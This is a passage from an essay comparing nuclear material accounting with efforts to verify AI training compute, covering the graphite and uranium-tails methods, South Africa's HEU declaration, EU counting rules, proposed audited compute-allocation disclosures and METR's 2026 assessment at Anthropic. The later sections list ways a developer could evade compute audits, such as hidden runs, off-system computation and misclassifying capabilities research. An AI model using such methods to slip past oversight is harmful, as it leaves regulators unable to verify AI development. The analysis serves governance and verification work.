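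Inspectors would take samples at several dozen points, and a computer model of the reactor would use the fluence at those points to estimate how much plutonium the reactor had made. Fetter predicted that the estimate would be accurate to within about 10%. The isotope measurements are accurate to a few percent, and most of the remaining error comes from the operating record, the reactor's design and the model. He called for a full-scale trial on a production reactor or a similar civilian one. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory later developed the idea into the graphite isotope ratio method and tested it on graphite from Trawsfynydd, a closed nuclear power station in Wales. Trawsfynydd was a useful choice because North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon is of the same general type.

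If Fetter's 10% is right, graphite could settle some of the disputes about plutonium but not others.

| Reactors | What is in doubt | What a 10% measurement would do |
|---|---|---|
| China, Jiuquan and Guangyuan | Power of 250 or 600 MWt each, and about 2 or 3.2 t of plutonium | Settle it |
| Russia, twelve reactors | Whether production was really close to 145 t | Test the estimate, but not narrow its ± 8 t |
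| North Korea, Yongbyon | Production of 56 to 70 kg | Test the estimate, with an error of about one weapon's worth |
| United States | Whether the reactors made 0.4 to 3 t more than reported | Leave it open, since 10% of Hanford's output alone is 6.7 t |
| Israel, Dimona | How much capacity went to tritium after 1986 | Leave it open |

Dimona is the hardest case. It is a heavy-water reactor, so it has no graphite core to sample, but inspectors could measure nickel isotopes in its steel instead. Those measurements would give the neutron fluence but would not show how many neutrons went to plutonium and how many to tritium. Fetter called it "virtually impossible" to tell the two apart this way. Inspectors could only confirm that the declared amounts of both were consistent with the fluence.

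### What uranium tails can show

An enrichment plant has no equivalent of the graphite core, but it leaves about 200 kg of waste uranium, called tails, for every kilogram of HEU it produces. However, it is hard to tell from the weight and uranium-235 content of the tails what the plant produced. Fetter calculated that a tonne of tails containing 0.2% uranium-235 could be left over from making either 5.5 kg of HEU or 220 kg of ordinary reactor fuel.

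His solution was a third isotope, uranium-234, which makes up about 0.005% of natural uranium. It is lighter than uranium-235, so a plant separates it faster. Making HEU takes a much longer chain of separation stages than making reactor fuel, and the longer chain strips more uranium-234 out of the tails. These are his results for tails at 0.2%:

| Uranium-235 in the product | Uranium-234 left in the tails (parts per million) |
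|---|---|
| 1% | 8.27 |
| 3% | 7.19 |
| 20% | 6.52 |
| 60% | 6.42 |
| 90% | 6.41 |

Tails from making weapon-grade uranium contain 11% less uranium-234 than tails from making 3% fuel, a difference that a mass spectrometer can easily detect. Inspectors can therefore use tails to expose a false claim that a country made only reactor fuel. Tails are much less useful for telling levels of HEU enrichment apart, because their uranium-234 content differs by only about 0.2% between a 60% product and a 90% one.

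The uranium-234 content of natural uranium can vary by more than 10% between deposits, which is as large as the signal, so inspectors would need samples of the ore or the product, or evidence that all the feed came from one source. A plant that withdrew fuel and HEU at the same time would leave tails with an intermediate value. Inspectors could check that value against the production records, but other production histories might fit it equally well.

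An owner could also hide some of the tails. Fetter thought this would be difficult on a large scale, and wrote that concealing a tenth of American HEU production would mean hiding 100,000 t of depleted uranium. That figure looks about four times too high. At 217 kg of tails per kilogram of HEU, a tenth of the 1,045 t that the United States produced would have left about 23,000 t, which would still fill more than 1,600 of the country's 14-tonne storage tanks. Hiding the tails from a small programme would be much easier, because 50 kg of HEU leave only about 11 t, less than one tank.

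Tails can also be dated, because uranium-235 decays slowly into protactinium-231. Fresh tails contain no protactinium-231, and a tonne at 0.2% uranium-235 gains about 60 micrograms over thirty years. An owner who wanted to hide a few years of HEU production would have to remove the tails from exactly those years, or the dates would contradict the falsified records.

### South Africa's declaration

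South Africa gave inspectors their best opportunity to compare a state's whole declared HEU production with the evidence. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and submitted an inventory of its nuclear material to the IAEA that autumn. All its HEU had come from one pilot plant near Pretoria, which closed in 1990. In 1993, Fetter noted that others had raised concerns about the amount declared.

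The inspectors calculated how much uranium-235 had entered the plant as feed and compared it with the amount in the declared product, the tails and the waste. The two amounts didn't match, so South Africa might have made more HEU than it had declared.

Balances of this kind are very sensitive to the tails. Each kilogram of 90% HEU contains 900 g of uranium-235, and the 217 kg of tails produced with it contain about 650 g more. If the average tails concentration were 0.30% but recorded as 0.25%, 109 g of uranium-235 would seem to be missing for every kilogram of HEU, or 12% of what the HEU contains. The plant's operators could have been honest and still have had records that suggested missing material, as the American inventory difference shows on a larger scale.

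The IAEA resolved the question by reviewing the plant's operating records with the people who had run it and recalculating how much HEU it could have produced. In 1993 the agency concluded that this amount was consistent with the declaration, given the uncertainties. That conclusion is weaker than confirming the exact figure, and no later measurement could have made it much stronger.

In March 1993, while the work was still going on, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. South Africa had already correctly declared the HEU from the bombs in its inventory, without saying what it had been for. The inspectors could confirm the amount only because the state opened its archives, let them visit the sites and made its staff available. None of the states whose stocks remain in dispute has done this.

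### What a training run leaves behind

A training run is over in months, and the same chips may be answering customers' questions the next day. Four kinds of evidence remain.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip logs | The developer, or the cloud company it rents from | How many chips worked on a job, and for how long | The operations performed, unless the logs also record number format and utilization |
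| Power records | The site's operator and its utility | An upper limit on the computation of the whole site | Which model the power went to |
| The model's weights | The developer, or everyone if it releases them | The number of parameters, and how many each token uses | The number of tokens and the length of the run |
| Staff testimony | Current and former employees | What a run was for, and whether unrecorded runs existed | Exact quantities |

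Chip logs are the most informative records, but they are recent and digital, and the party that keeps them has a motive to change them. Fetter worried about the same weakness in 1993. Power records are harder to fake because a second company bills for the electricity, though that check is missing when a site generates its own power, as xAI's did. Testimony matters most when the other records are incomplete. An employee can reveal a run that never appeared in a log, just as Vanunu revealed an underground plant that no satellite could see.

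Combining the evidence gives a stronger check than any one part. An auditor could calculate the number of operations once from the weights and token count and again from the chip logs. Outsiders made both kinds of calculation for DeepSeek-V3, but took the inputs from one report instead of separate records. The auditor could also repeat a small piece of the training and compare the result with what the developer saved. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for parties that distrust each other. It uses taps on the network cables between servers, recomputation of sampled work, and physical monitoring of the site, so that neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment.

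Such access can expose secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares AI with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also an opportunity for espionage. The article argues that monitoring computation poses the same problem, because each additional assurance may expose something valuable. The problem is larger for AI than for old reactors. The history of a closed plutonium plant has little commercial value, but a rival could use a log of the experiments behind a new model to decide what to try next.

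### How Europe tells developers to count

Before anyone can check a figure, the parties have to agree on what it includes. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act for providers of general-purpose models, the total includes the computation behind any activity meant to improve a model's capabilities before its release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and not only the final pre-training run. If one model writes answers to train another, the FLOP used to generate them count toward the second model's total.

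Providers can calculate training compute from hardware or by counting operations, the same two methods Epoch AI uses, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A company with its own logs can easily meet that standard, which is far tighter than the factor of 3 Epoch AI allows for its best estimates.

But a 30% margin matters near the threshold. An operation count puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the true figure could be as high as 1.2 × 10²⁵. The provider could therefore report a total below 10²⁵ and satisfy the accuracy rule even if the model was above the threshold. The rule also depends on the provider's own judgement. The Commission can ask for documents, but the guidelines do not require an independent auditor to confirm the number first.

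### Audited compute reports

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed such an audit in November 2026. The audit was meant to show how AI companies use their chips, rather than to measure single models. The group wants the companies to slow down by moving chips away from research that makes models more capable, and no one could trust a promise to do so without that information.

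Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, writes that an auditor has to check that the computation it can see matches the company's claims, and also rule out computation it can't see. The IAEA similarly checks whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Checking completeness was manageable for South Africa because the country's HEU came from one plant. It is harder for a company that rents chips from several cloud providers on several continents.

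A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or program responsible. For research jobs it also logs the code and data. For jobs that run a finished model, it records which model and how many tokens.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs by purpose. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.
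3. It publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancy that the auditor could not resolve. In the authors' example, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, customers take 19%, and 7% is idle.
4. An outside auditor verifies the result.

The published report would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute outside that category were disguised capabilities research, 30 draws would have a 0.9³⁰, or 4%, chance of missing all of it. If only 2% were disguised, a single report would miss it 55% of the time, but 26 reports a year would almost certainly include some of it. However, someone would still have to recognise the disguised project from its description, and the proposal acknowledges that capabilities research is hard to define.

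Dean and Larsen list seven attacks on the scheme, most of them on the logging. They say a company could carry out two of them without an outright lie, by using computation outside the system that the auditor sees or by classifying capabilities research as something else. They also list deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. To make false reports riskier, they would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial filings or another channel with real liability.

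They think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. Nobody has tested this claim. In the copy on the project's blog (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they add that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

Even if 6% is achievable, it is an error in the allocation of a whole fleet, not in one model's training compute. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, then Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents for Anthropic implies an error of about 71,000 H100-equivalents. At 20% of their peak FP8 speed, these could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the American legal threshold, in 41 days, so eight or nine hidden runs of that size could fit within the error each year.

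The logs themselves would be more useful than the published split for estimating a single model's training compute, though the proposal doesn't ask for a model's name on research jobs. An auditor could add up the chip-hours of the jobs that used a particular training program and dataset. Converting the total into FLOP would still require the utilization, which varies so much that DeepSeek's published chip-hours for R1 left its training compute uncertain by a factor of more than 100.

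### METR inside Anthropic

The closest thing to an inspection so far took place at Anthropic in 2026. The year before, Anthropic had shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and had told the reviewers how much effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) had grown from one model to the next. The reviewers' follow-up questions also helped Anthropic notice miscommunications among its staff, which shows one advantage of interviews over documents.

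The 2026 assessment went much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on training compute, benchmarks, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and did not audit any model's FLOP.

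METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted material was open to more than one interpretation. As a result, readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

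Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible and would apply to almost any detailed compute record, so the same conflict is likely to arise whenever an auditor wants to publish what it has seen.

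Some of what METR could publish bears directly on compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its statement that "the acceleration was not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Anthropic's scores had been growing about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and several outsiders overestimated the compute by using past trends to convert that growth into FLOP. However, METR's statement covers only how fast compute grew, not how much was used. It also came a month before McCandlish announced that most of the 2026 Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it can't be treated as an audit of that ceiling.

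The report also reveals three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Outsiders could not have counted these runs or estimated their compute, because there was no release, price or public benchmark score to work from.
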